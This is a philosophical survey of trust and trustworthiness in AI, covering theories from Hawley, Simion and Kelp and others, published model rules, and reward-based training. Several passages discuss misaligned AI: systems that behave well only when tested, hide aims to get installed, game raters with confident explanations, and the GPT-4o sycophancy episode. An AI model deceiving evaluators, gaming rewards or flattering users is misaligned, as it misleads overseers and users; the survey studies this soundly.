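Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" while granting most of what its critics say, including that current systems have no motives, will or moral obligations. But they are also dissatisfied with the usual alternative, which treats trust in AI as a matter of performance. In Andrea Ferrario's version, a doctor first relies on a diagnostic system while checking how well it performs, and she trusts it once she is willing to use it without collecting further information about it. Zanotti and colleagues object that this makes a trustworthy system hard to distinguish from a reliable one.

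They propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as different notions with a shared core. "Trustworthy" would then refer to the ethically important aspects of how people design and use a system. Suppose a hospital buys a program that detects skin cancer accurately on average but misses many cases on dark skin, because its developers had few images of dark skin to train it on. The hospital could call the program reliable and publish its high average accuracy. Under this proposal, it would also have to ask who chose the images and who decided that the errors were acceptable.

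This gives the European guidelines a sensible meaning, and it avoids Metzinger's objection by giving up the claim that a machine is trustworthy in the way a person is. It also implies that what matters is mostly how developers and users behave. Ryan wanted to keep attention on their behavior too, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which word to use.

### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects the assumption that trust must be directed at an agent. In the sense he describes, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. Someone walking on a pavement trusts the ground and thinks about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step. She still relies on the ground when she puts her weight on it, but she does not trust it. Nguyen quotes a manual that tells trail runners not to trust wooden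 bridges and stiles. The runners still have to cross them, but they should slow down and pay attention.

Nguyen accepts Baier's test that trust can be betrayed, and argues that trust in objects meets it. Climbers feel something much sharper than disappointment when a rope turns out to be bad. He thinks this is because we make trusted things part of our own functioning, so when they fail we feel as we do when our memory or our hands betray us. He also denies that trusting an object always means trusting its makers. A climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since she bought it, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant to that.

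This undermines Ryan's second step unless he distinguishes feeling betrayed from having good reason to feel betrayed, because his examples of lifts and dogs show only how people usually react. But Nguyen thinks the unquestioning attitude is only one form of trust, alongside forms that involve goodwill or commitment.

Nguyen's account describes the person who trusts more than it describes what makes something trustworthy. The woman with the bill-paying agent trusts it in his sense from the day she stops checking her account, whatever the agent is like. Her trust is well placed if the agent keeps performing when nobody is checking. An AI agent is a harder case than a rope because, unlike a rope, it might behave differently when nobody is checking.

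### Choosing a concept

The philosopher Juri Viehoff suggested asking which concept of trust would serve us best, rather than what trust really is. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, help to explain behaviour, fit people's emotional reactions and make sense of distrust. Viehoff argued that if everybody shared and understood one concept, it would matter little whether it covered machines, but in practice people use the word in different ways. Viehoff found the familiar warnings against extending it to machines, such as the risk of treating them as human, inconclusive, and thought that critics had overlooked a drawback of a concept that excludes machines, which is that it makes distrusting a machine as much a mistake as trusting one.

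On Hawley's theory, both trust and distrust require a commitment, so we cannot distrust a machine that has none. Ryan would say that we can call a bad system unreliable instead, and for a faulty lift that is enough. It seems less adequate for a misaligned AI that behaves well in tests and pursues something else afterwards. Calling such a system "unreliable" suggests that it fails at random, whereas people want to warn each other that its good record is misleading. I think this is the best reason for applying the word "distrust" to machines, though it does not show that any machine has the motives or commitments that would make it trustworthy.

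### Is reliability enough?

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argue that we do not need trustworthy AI. For them, a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons, and AI cannot recognise such reasons. A reliable agent is consistently competent, meaning it succeeds at its task and would also succeed in other relevant situations.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that estimates how likely the family is to need the agency's involvement in the long run. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a certain level. Otherwise, a member of staff decides. The tool tends to raise the score as reports accumulate and, unlike staff, it cannot allow for parents in custody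 disputes who repeatedly report each other out of spite. If its developers trained it to discount such reports, some people might call it more accountable. Dorsch and Deroy would call it more reliable, and they recommend saying "trustworthy" only when the word means more than "reliable". In their view, staff need good information about when the tool is likely to be right, so that they can decide how much weight to give it.

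One critic has replied that reliability scores can guide people only so far, which may leave some role for trustworthy AI if anyone can build it. Dorsch and Deroy also restrict their argument to systems trained on data for which there is a correct answer. An agent's bill payments can be checked against such an answer, but if two bills were due and the account could cover only one, there may be no agreed answer to whether the agent used its discretion well.

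However, their definition of reliability is more demanding than it looks, because it includes what an agent would do in relevant situations that have not arisen. Hardin's Trifonov was never reliable by that standard, even while he was repaying every loan. This kind of reliability is most of what the woman wants from her agent, but to estimate it she has to ask what produces the agent's behaviour, which raises the questions about interests, responsiveness and commitments again.

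Nicholas George Carroll argues that we should prefer merely reliable AI even if we could build trustworthy AI. According to a summary of the paper in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, Carroll draws three possible standards for trustworthiness from the goodwill view: an AI might be capable of ill will but have none, it might have friendly feelings, or it might treat our dependence on it as a compelling reason to act. Current systems meet none of these standards, but future ones might. Carroll gives the example of an artificial nanny. One that looks after a child out of friendly feelings would betray the family if those feelings failed, whereas one that is merely reliable, like a bookshelf, could break down but not betray anyone.

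Betrayal may well be worse than a breakdown, but it matters how often each would happen. Suppose that the merely reliable nanny fails the child on four days in 10,000, always through a malfunction. The caring nanny malfunctions on only one day in 10,000, because it notices dangers that nobody planned for, but it betrays the family on another. If a malfunction counts as 1 unit of harm and a betrayal as *b*, the totals are 4 and 1 + *b*, so the merely reliable nanny is the better choice only if a betrayal is more than three times as bad as a malfunction. Carroll's argument also assumes that developers can choose which kind of nanny they get. Someone who builds a bookshelf can be sure that it is merely reliable, but developers who train an AI by reward may not know what dispositions they have produced.

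## Commitments for AI systems, from 2021: contracts, functions and who is bound

Hawley's theory suits machines better than most theories of trust because it sets no conditions on motives, but it leaves open how a machine could have a commitment. Since 2021, several answers have come from computer scientists and philosophers. Some of them place the commitment in a written specification or in the system's purpose. Others think the commitments belong to the company that built the system or the organisation that uses it.

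### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, took the idea of commitment from Hawley and Tallant and gave it a form that engineers could test. They argued that people always trust an AI model to uphold some contract, meaning a stated requirement such as classifying images correctly or treating racial groups alike. Their definitions are short:

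- A model is trustworthy to contract C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- A person trusts the model to C if she perceives it as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to what it does.

They wanted contracts to be explicit because whether a system can be trusted can depend on which contract someone has in mind. One of their examples is a program that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose it assesses loan applicants and is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones. If the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can still trust it about salaried applicants.

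Jacovi and colleagues called trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, an experimenter can measure people's trust, make the model worse, and measure again. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional will trust it just as much after it gets worse. Her trust was therefore unwarranted from the start, even if the tool was reliable then.

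The weak point of this definition is the word "capable". Jacovi and colleagues could define trustworthiness by capability because they assumed that an AI has no real intentions, so one that can keep a contract will keep it. That is reasonable for a program that sorts images. But an AI agent may be able to pay every bill and still not pay them all, and a misaligned AI that behaves well only when it detects a test is still capable of keeping the contract. They also held that a model can pass a good evaluation only if it is capable of keeping the contract, but for agents, passing would have to show that the model will keep the contract when nobody is testing it.

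They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation, but they meant the developer's obligation. Their definitions leave out cases where a user trusts a model because she trusts the people who made it, which they counted as trust between people. In Hawley's theory, the trustworthy party is also the one with the commitment, whereas here the model is trustworthy and the developer has the obligation.

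### An accuracy of 90 per cent

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, used such contracts to decide when an AI system that keeps changing is still the same system. Developers have to retrain these systems as conditions change, so the physical parts and the program are a poor guide. Ferrario looked instead at the system's job, its set of contracts (its "trustworthiness profile") and how well it is meeting them. In a simple case the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90 per cent, and the system's level of trustworthiness τ at a time t is

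- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent,
- τ(t) = 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90 per cent,
- τ(t) = 0 if it is lower.

A system at one time is identical to a system at another if the job, the contracts and the value of τ are all the same. Suppose a hospital's program for finding fractures in X-rays is 94 per cent accurate in January, 91 per cent in June and 86 per cent in December, after the hospital buys new scanners. The June program is identical to the January program because τ is 1 in both months. By December τ has fallen to 0.5, so the original system no longer exists. In a similar example from Ferrario, two hospitals buy copies of the same diagnostic tool, and the copies stop being identical once one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other does not.

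A contract of this kind is harder to check than to state. If the hospital tests the program on 200 randomly chosen X-rays, a program whose true accuracy is only 88 per cent has a more than one-in-five chance of getting at least 90 per cent of them right.

Ferrario's criterion has an odd consequence if one reads the contract as the system's own commitment. A person who breaks a promise is still the person who made it and can apologise and make amends. But if breaking the contract ends the system's existence, only the company or the hospital is left to answer for the breach. Ferrario was not trying to explain blame, though, and the criterion addresses a practical problem for regulators, who must decide whether an approval given in January still covers the program in December.

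### Obligations from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp tried to show that the AI system itself has obligations. They began with official checklists such as the European one. A checklist that includes safety, fairness and explainability, without an explanation of why they belong there, offers little guidance about a new kind of system. Simion and Kelp thought the goodwill view could not supply that explanation, because people sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer could be yes or no even if the car has no will.

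Hawley's theory looked more promising to them. A designer's plan could be treated as the machine's commitments, so that a program for diagnosing cancer is "committed" to working as its designers intended. But suppose the designers left out the ability to recognise the most common tumours. The program does everything in its plan, so on this view it would be as trustworthy as one that finds them. The designers could even add a line that makes the program crash whenever it meets a common tumour, and it would still keep its commitments.

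Hawley held that people take on further commitments when they enter a role, and one might extend this to any program that diagnoses cancer. Simion and Kelp replied that if a machine's commitments come from design plans, a commitment shared by all such programs would need a design plan for the whole kind, and there isn't one. This is a good objection to deriving the commitments from design plans, but Hawley's defenders can point to another source. A hospital that presents the program to patients as a diagnostic tool gives them reason to expect that it will find ordinary tumours, whatever its designers wrote down.

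Simion and Kelp also object that a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere has no unfulfilled commitments, so Hawley's theory seems to make it perfectly trustworthy. They think it is less trustworthy than a car that usually arrives. Many passengers would call it useless rather than untrustworthy, which is close to Hawley's view of over-cautious people.

Simion and Kelp's own theory defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derives a machine's obligations from its functions. A *design function* comes from what the designers intended, whether or not the thing ever works. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they did so in our ancestors, who benefited from it, and this is part of the reason why there are hearts today. A knife has both kinds of function, since its maker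 meant it to cut and earlier knives were worth copying because they cut. Either kind sets a standard for how the thing ought to work. For the defective cancer program, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier programs of this kind recognised tumours.
2. This was useful, and it helps explain why people go on making such programs.
3. Recognising tumours is therefore an etiological function of the kind, and each program ought to work in a way that reliably does so under normal conditions.
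4. The defective program meets the norms of its design but not this one, and where the two conflict the etiological norm takes priority.

The theory also explains the checklists. A property belongs on a system's list if the system needs it to function properly. A program that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know what to change. A diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients, because they could not follow the explanation.

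This does separate trustworthiness from reliability, though not where most philosophers draw the line. A burglar can rely on a lock that springs open whenever someone kicks the door, but it is not a trustworthy lock. The theory does not obviously provide an obligation of the kind that matters for blame. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, objected that a system can have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answered that functions require less than Choi supposed. A satellite navigation unit that nobody installs violates no obligation, because a function only requires a thing to do its job when it is running normally in normal conditions. The main question is still why poor functioning should count as breaking an obligation and not just as a fault. The "ought" in "this ought to find tumours" may be no stronger than the one Nickel's driver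 applies to her car.

### The recommender and the gang member

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, granted that machines have obligations of this kind and asked which functions produce the ones that matter for trust. The cancer program and programs that recognise faces have a representational function, meaning that their job is to get something right about the world. But most of the systems that attract attention have other kinds of function. AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, writes useful computer programs. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching so that they see more advertisements, even when this means suggesting conspiracy theories. Carter put ChatGPT in the same group because its developers had optimised it for fluent conversation over accuracy. This is less true of later language models, which companies also train on problems with checkable answers.

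Simion and Kelp therefore faced a dilemma. If every function counts, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter thought plainly wrong. If only representational functions count, the recommender is not trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode or most other AI, so the theory would predict far too much untrustworthiness.

Kelp and Simion chose to count every function and accepted the result. They replied that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories, because preventing them was never its function. In the same way, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out the killings that the boss orders. Moral norms bear on whether people should use or modify the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is.

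The comparison weakens their case, because the gang member is trustworthy *to the boss*. His victims have no reason to trust him, and a viewer who hopes for worthwhile suggestions learns nothing useful from hearing that the recommender does what YouTube wants. The theory specifies what a system is trustworthy to do, but not who is supposed to trust it. Suppose that bill-paying agents spread because energy companies pay a commission for each customer the agents bring them. Winning customers would then be an etiological function of such agents. An agent that moved a woman to a more expensive tariff would be working properly, even if its designer wanted to save her money, because etiological norms take priority.

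Rune Nyrup, who raised a similar objection, proposed that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. The woman's agent would owe her roughly what a clerk owes a client, so it could not sell her custom to the highest bidder. Kelp and Simion objected that machines have taken over many human jobs, and that a factory robot does not become subject to moral norms because it replaced a worker. But many of the norms of a clerk's job are not especially moral. A machine can meet or miss standards such as paying on time and asking before spending more than usual. Nyrup's proposal gives a better account than Simion and Kelp's of what the agent should do, although someone else may still have to answer for its failures.

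### Song's defence of goodwill

Fei Song defended the goodwill view against Simion and Kelp. According to their summary, she argued that excluding today's AI systems is not a serious problem for the view, since philosophers disagree about whether any AI is trustworthy, and that the view could still admit future systems with wills of their own. She also thought their theory had an unwelcome consequence. If trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, and we can trust AI, then AI can betray us.

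Her alternative was to trust the network that a system belongs to, which includes people. A network is trustworthy if the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable. On this view, a patient can trust a clinic that uses the cancer program if its doctors mean well and the program works. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since reworked this account in *Beyond the algorithm*.

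Kelp and Simion replied that the disagreement about trustworthy AI exists largely because people accept theories like the goodwill view, so it cannot be used to defend those theories. They also denied that betrayal by a machine is absurd. Following Hawley, they distinguished betrayal, which violates a normative expectation, from disappointment, which violates a predictive one. Machines have functions, and functions bring norms, so we can have normative expectations of machines. If Song insists that nobody can trust a machine, she has to say that people are mistaken when they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's wreck.

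The appeal to Hawley is the least convincing part of this reply. She grounded normative expectations in commitments, and denied that a shelf has any commitment to hold up books, although that is its function. If functional norms were enough for betrayal, a failing heart would betray its owner. Kelp and Simion have a stronger objection to Song's network. Song's conditions would make a hospital trustworthy even if the way its parts fit together led it to treat some groups of patients unjustly, as can happen when everyone in it means well and every machine works.

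They also argued on practical grounds that we need a theory on which AI systems can be trustworthy. Some systems are already better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients will lose out if they refuse to rely on systems they do not trust. But a patient who doubts the program presumably wants to know how often it misses tumours in people like her, and the hospital can tell her that without settling what "trustworthy" means.

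### Trusting companies and hospitals

If the system has no commitments, we could look instead to the companies and organisations behind it, but Hawley herself doubted that this would help. In 2017 she argued that the distinction between trust and reliance is of little use for groups. She thought that when people seem to resent a company, they are really blaming individuals in it or some wider social structure. She also didn't think that an organisation chooses its words as a person does, since it produces statements "via the functioning of internal mechanisms". She accepted that we need better institutions, but believed we could pursue them by asking whether they are reliable.

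Matthew Bennett answered her in *Trusting groups*. He conceded that resentment of a group may be out of place, even after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which the oil company BP's negligence killed 11 workers, but he denied that trust depends on resentment. A corrupt politician can rely on weak courts to let him off without trusting them. Someone who suspects a local factory of polluting the river can test the water or take the company's word that it isn't, and the company's honesty matters only if they take its word.

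On Bennett's version of the commitment account, anything we trust must be able to make commitments, deliver on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. He argued that many organisations can do all three. A company signs contracts and takes on legal duties, works out what they require, and sometimes changes course when a union or a customer objects. Its commitments survive changes of staff, and it can fail to meet them even when all its employees are conscientious, so these commitments are not just those of its members.

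A language model can respond to reasons, often faster than a company can, and it can work out what an instruction requires in a new situation. But it is doubtful that the model has the first ability this test requires, because it is not clear that anything it does counts as making a commitment. Bennett also departed from Hawley by requiring that the commitment motivate the trustee. His example is a friend who forgets her promise to meet him at the pub and turns up only because she made the same promise to someone else. An agent that paid bills out of trained habit would fail this condition even if it had acquired a commitment to pay them.

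Commitments may bind the organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, extend Hawley's theory to hospitals. They discuss NarxCare, software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Doctors may believe the score over the patient's own account of her pain, and she has no effective way to find out what raised it or to clear her record. The hospital has undertaken to care for her and chose to consult the score, whatever one thinks the software owes her.

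De Proost and Pozzi changed Hawley's definition of distrust in two ways. They allowed distrust to coexist with reliance, because a patient may distrust the only hospital within reach and still have to use it. They also allowed distrust to be justified when there is no commitment but there ought to be one. The second change matters for AI companies, which could otherwise escape justified distrust by promising nothing. It also brings the theory close to Tallant's, which replaces what someone is committed to do with what they ought to do.

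Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, drew on Walker's work and on an earlier account of trust in institutions. They understand an AI system broadly, as a complex system spread across a larger institution, and call it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. Suppose a bank's program rejects a man for three missed payments, and he was in a coma when he missed them. The program may have no field for the coma, but the bank can respond to it if somebody hears appeals. The three conditions are stricter than reliability but do not require the software to be a moral agent.

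Purves and colleagues restricted their account to decisions about whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm, such as a loan. A personal agent that pays bills would therefore be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy under it. Their account is most useful where an institution stands between the software and the people it affects. But the woman with the agent deals with the software directly, and the company behind it may never look at her case.

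### Published rules as commitments

AI companies have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave, and these look like the explicit contracts that Jacovi and colleagues asked for. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. It describes how the company intends its models to behave and ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, which generally override instructions from users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for most of its guidance and says Anthropic hopes Claude will come to hold these values as its own. Microsoft followed in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct. THE Journal reported that month in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to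 fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

The company's commitment is easier to establish. A company that publishes such a document knows that people will form expectations because of it, and Hawley thought that letting others form expectations without correcting them can be enough to create a commitment. But the company is committed to less than it may seem. Training does not guarantee behaviour, so a company that promised its models would *always* follow the rules would be committing to more than it could deliver, which Hawley counted as untrustworthy. A careful company commits to training and testing its models against the rules, and to being open about where they fall short. That gives the public a standard for criticising the company, but it does not settle who will pay the late fee if the woman's agent misses a bill.

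She would also have to notice whose instructions the rules put first. If she uses the agent through her bank's app, the bank's instructions may outrank hers. The rules can also change. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, whereas a person who has made a promise cannot rewrite it alone.

Whether the *model* has a commitment is a separate question, as Microsoft's draft shows. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training and planned to develop models under a revised version from 2027, so it had told the public something about its intentions without changing any model. Simion and Kelp's theory implies that a model trained on its company's rules ought to follow them, because they express what its designers intend, unless the history of such models has given it a function that overrides them. By Hawley's standard this is not yet a commitment, just as a shelf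 is not committed to its maker's plans for it.

Anthropic's hope that Claude will endorse its constitution comes closer to what Hawley's theory needs. If a model accepts the rules, perhaps they become its commitments, as a clerk's duties become hers when she accepts the job. But the training that teaches the model the rules may also teach it to express agreement with them, and might have taught it to express agreement with quite different rules. This does not prove that the agreement is empty, since people who were brought up to value honesty can certainly make commitments. Other people, however, can see a person question her upbringing, reject parts of it and keep to the rest even when that puts her at a disadvantage. A model's agreement would be better evidence of commitment if the model objected to some of the rules for consistent reasons and kept to the others when breaking them would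 have earned it a higher score.

### Whether a language model can promise

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, a Canadian, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

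Philosophers have examined whether a model could speak for itself, mostly by asking whether it can assert anything. This matters for promising if Hawley was right that every assertion includes a promise to speak truthfully. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when those outputs are wrong. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for accuracy may let a model meet it, but such models still fail the second. People can use a model to make assertions on their own behalf, as Air Canada in effect did.

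Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne reach a less negative conclusion in *Chatting with Bots*. They find serious arguments on both sides, and they compare chatbots to young children, who say things before they have fully mastered asserting. They call what chatbots do proto-assertion. A parent who hears a three-year-old say "I'll tidy up tomorrow" may well remind the child the next day, but would be foolish to plan around it. The comparison is helpful but limited, because the parent's reminder is partly meant to teach the child what promising involves. A user who reproaches a chatbot usually has no such effect on it, unless the company uses the conversation for training.

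Sanctions seem even more important for promises than for assertions, because someone who makes a promise accepts in advance that others may hold her to it. If the woman's agent writes on Monday that it will pay the electricity bill on Thursday, and it doesn't, she can complain to it, and it will probably apologise. She can also cancel her subscription, but the company bears that cost. Whether the agent itself can be penalised depends on whether it has interests, which we would also need to know to apply Hardin's theory.

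A promise also needs someone to keep it when the time comes. The company may replace the model on Wednesday, so that a different one runs the agent on Thursday with access to the same notes. The new model can read the note about the bill and pay it, as a new clerk keeps the appointments her predecessor made. Those appointments were the office's commitment, and nobody would say that the new clerk had promised anything. Bennett likewise described organisations as having commitments that survive a change of staff. This is the most natural way to understand "I'll pay it on Thursday" when it comes from an agent that a company updates every few months, and it makes the company the party that has promised.

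## Training an AI to seek good opinion, from 2021

If a model cannot yet bind itself with a promise, its developers could instead try to make it care what people think of it. In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Melvin Chen (2021) proposed doing this with reward-based training. Chen adopted Pettit's argument that people are reliable partly because they want others to think well of them, and asked how an engineer might give a machine a similar motive.

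### Esteem as a reward

Chen doubted that engineers could make AI systems loyal, virtuous or prudent, the dispositions Pettit counted as trustworthiness. Because trust-responsiveness requires none of these, he thought engineers could aim for it instead. He rejected the easy method of giving robots faces that smile or look like a baby's. People tend to trust such faces, so they would trust the robot more without its deserving it. The desire for esteem seemed better to Chen because someone who wants to keep a good reputation has a reason to behave well.

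His design uses the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the states the system can be in, such as what it knows about a loan applicant,
- the actions open to it,
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state,
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, like the δ in the trust game,
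- a reward function, which gives a number for how well the system is doing at each step.

The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes discounted reward. Chen proposes changing only the reward function, so that it includes ratings from the system's trustors and from reliable third parties.

His example is a system that scores people's creditworthiness. The lenders who rely on the scores, and the economists and government agencies interested in them, would rate the system much as guests review hotels. Ratings from well-regarded raters would count for more.

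Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. A lender, an economist and a regulator rate each score from 1 to 5, and their ratings have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When a score proves right they give 5, 4 and 4, which makes the reward 4.5. When it proves wrong they give 1, 2 and 2, which makes it 1.5. The system knows little about one applicant. It can score her at once, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, or first ask for a bank statement, which raises the chance to 95 per cent but takes an extra step. With γ at 0.9, the expected rewards are

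- scoring at once: 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.6,
- asking first: 0.9 × (0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 1.5) ≈ 3.9.

Training would therefore make the system ask for bank statements more often. It would take more care because careful work earns better ratings, which is the result Chen wanted.

He also suggested inferring the reward function from the conduct of a trustworthy example, such as an experienced loan officer. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An officer who always asks for a bank statement may want accurate scores, or may be afraid of the auditors. Chen hoped to extract an "esteem-sensitive" reward from her behaviour. If she is trustworthy in Pettit's sense, however, she does not act from a desire for esteem, and a reward based on it would misdescribe her motives.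 The method looks more useful for copying trustworthy conduct than for producing a desire for esteem.

### Does the system respond to being trusted?

Pettit's shop assistant knows before he locks up that his employer trusts him, but in Chen's design the ratings come after the work. Suppose one bank follows the system's scores without checking them, while another has its staff redo every score. If nothing in the input distinguishes the two banks, the system will treat their applicants alike, so the first bank's trust will not affect what the system does.

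Chen wrote that trust-responsiveness requires "a conscious awareness that one is being counted on" as well as competence. He argued that a system connected to the world in the right way could have rudimentary intentional states, which are states about something, such as a borrower's bank statement. But a system can have a state about a bank statement without being aware that a bank is counting on it, and Chen did not explain how the system would acquire that awareness.

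Developers could tell the system which bank doesn't check. Training might then lead it to take more care over that bank's applicants, or to take less care, since errors that nobody checks are less likely to lower its ratings.

Another problem is that Chen's list of raters includes lenders, economists and government agencies, but not the applicants, who may have the most to lose. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant, she cannot prove the score wrong by repaying the loan. The lender will probably not notice the mistake, and the system's ratings will not suffer.

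### Reward in training and incentives in use

The shop assistant's desire for esteem works as an incentive because he stands to lose esteem at the moment he could steal. Ratings used as a reward in training instead adjust the model, which need not want good ratings afterwards or even represent them. Companies also commonly stop adjusting a model before they release it. A user's approval may then help shape a later version, but it gives nothing to the version she is using.

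Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagined someone who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the agent led to that action, which is probably something like recognising trash and picking it up. The presses need not teach the agent to care about the button. If the training happens in a blue room, blue walls accompany every reward, but nobody expects the agent to want them. Turner also compared training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make this their overriding aim.

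The argument has limits, some of which Turner stated. It concerns a family of algorithms that adjust an agent's policy directly and does not analyse training that starts from a language model. Turner also expected that intelligent agents might care about reward to some degree, as some people do. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports a stronger objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

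A later analysis is compatible with each of these positions. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that training can strengthen any motive that leads to high-scoring behaviour. Three credit-scoring systems might earn identical ratings in training, though one wants its scores to be accurate, another wants good ratings, and the third wants control of the bank's computers and earns good ratings so that the bank will install it. Once in use, they could behave very differently. Mallen and Shlegeris add that training can favour a desire for things that usually accompany success, such as praise from developers. A desire for good opinion could therefore arise even if nobody had built esteem into the reward.

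They describe a test that might separate some of these motives, in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. For example, the bank could promise top ratings for a score that everyone knows is wrong. A system that wanted ratings would accept, while one that wanted accurate scores would refuse. But a system that wanted to be installed might also refuse, to hide its real aims. Motives may also shift after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change what it wants.

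Training on esteem could therefore produce something better than Pettit's vain assistant. If it left the system with a settled disposition to score accurately, the system might do so even where nobody could discover a mistake. But it would not be trust-responsive in Pettit's sense, because esteem would have shaped the system without being its reason for acting. A habit of impressing raters could last just as long, even with users who would rather hear the truth.

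### Approval that nobody earned

In the credit-scoring example, the raters knew whether each score was right, but real loans can take years to fail. Suppose the raters give their marks within a week, and the system has a third option of scoring the applicant at once and attaching a confident, well-written explanation. If the explanation earns this option an average mark of 4.6, it beats asking for a bank statement, and training will make it more common even though 30 per cent of the scores are wrong.

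Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the general mistake, which is that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. The bank wants a highly rated system only because it expects high ratings to go with accurate scores. Chen acknowledged in a footnote that a system might exploit flaws in its reward, but replied that all AI researchers face this problem and that a proposal need not be foolproof to deserve attention. That is fair, but esteem is especially easy to exploit because it depends on the impression a system makes, and a system that writes its own explanations can shape that impression directly.

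In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

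Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' approval. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

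The ratings resembled the hotel reviews Chen had in mind. The expert testers were much like his well-regarded third parties, but their doubts counted for too little when OpenAI decided to release the model. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with advice that users come to regret, though a user may stay satisfied for years with a model that never tells her she is wrong.

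The episode is weaker evidence about esteem as a reward than it first seems, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift.

### Does training for approval still produce flattery?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more precise account of how approval can amplify flattery. It analyses training in which a language model's answers are scored by a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

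Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its answers, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0. With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers becomes

0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.40,

and with β at 2 it is about 0.65. If correcting earned the extra point instead, the share would fall to about 0.08 with β at 1.

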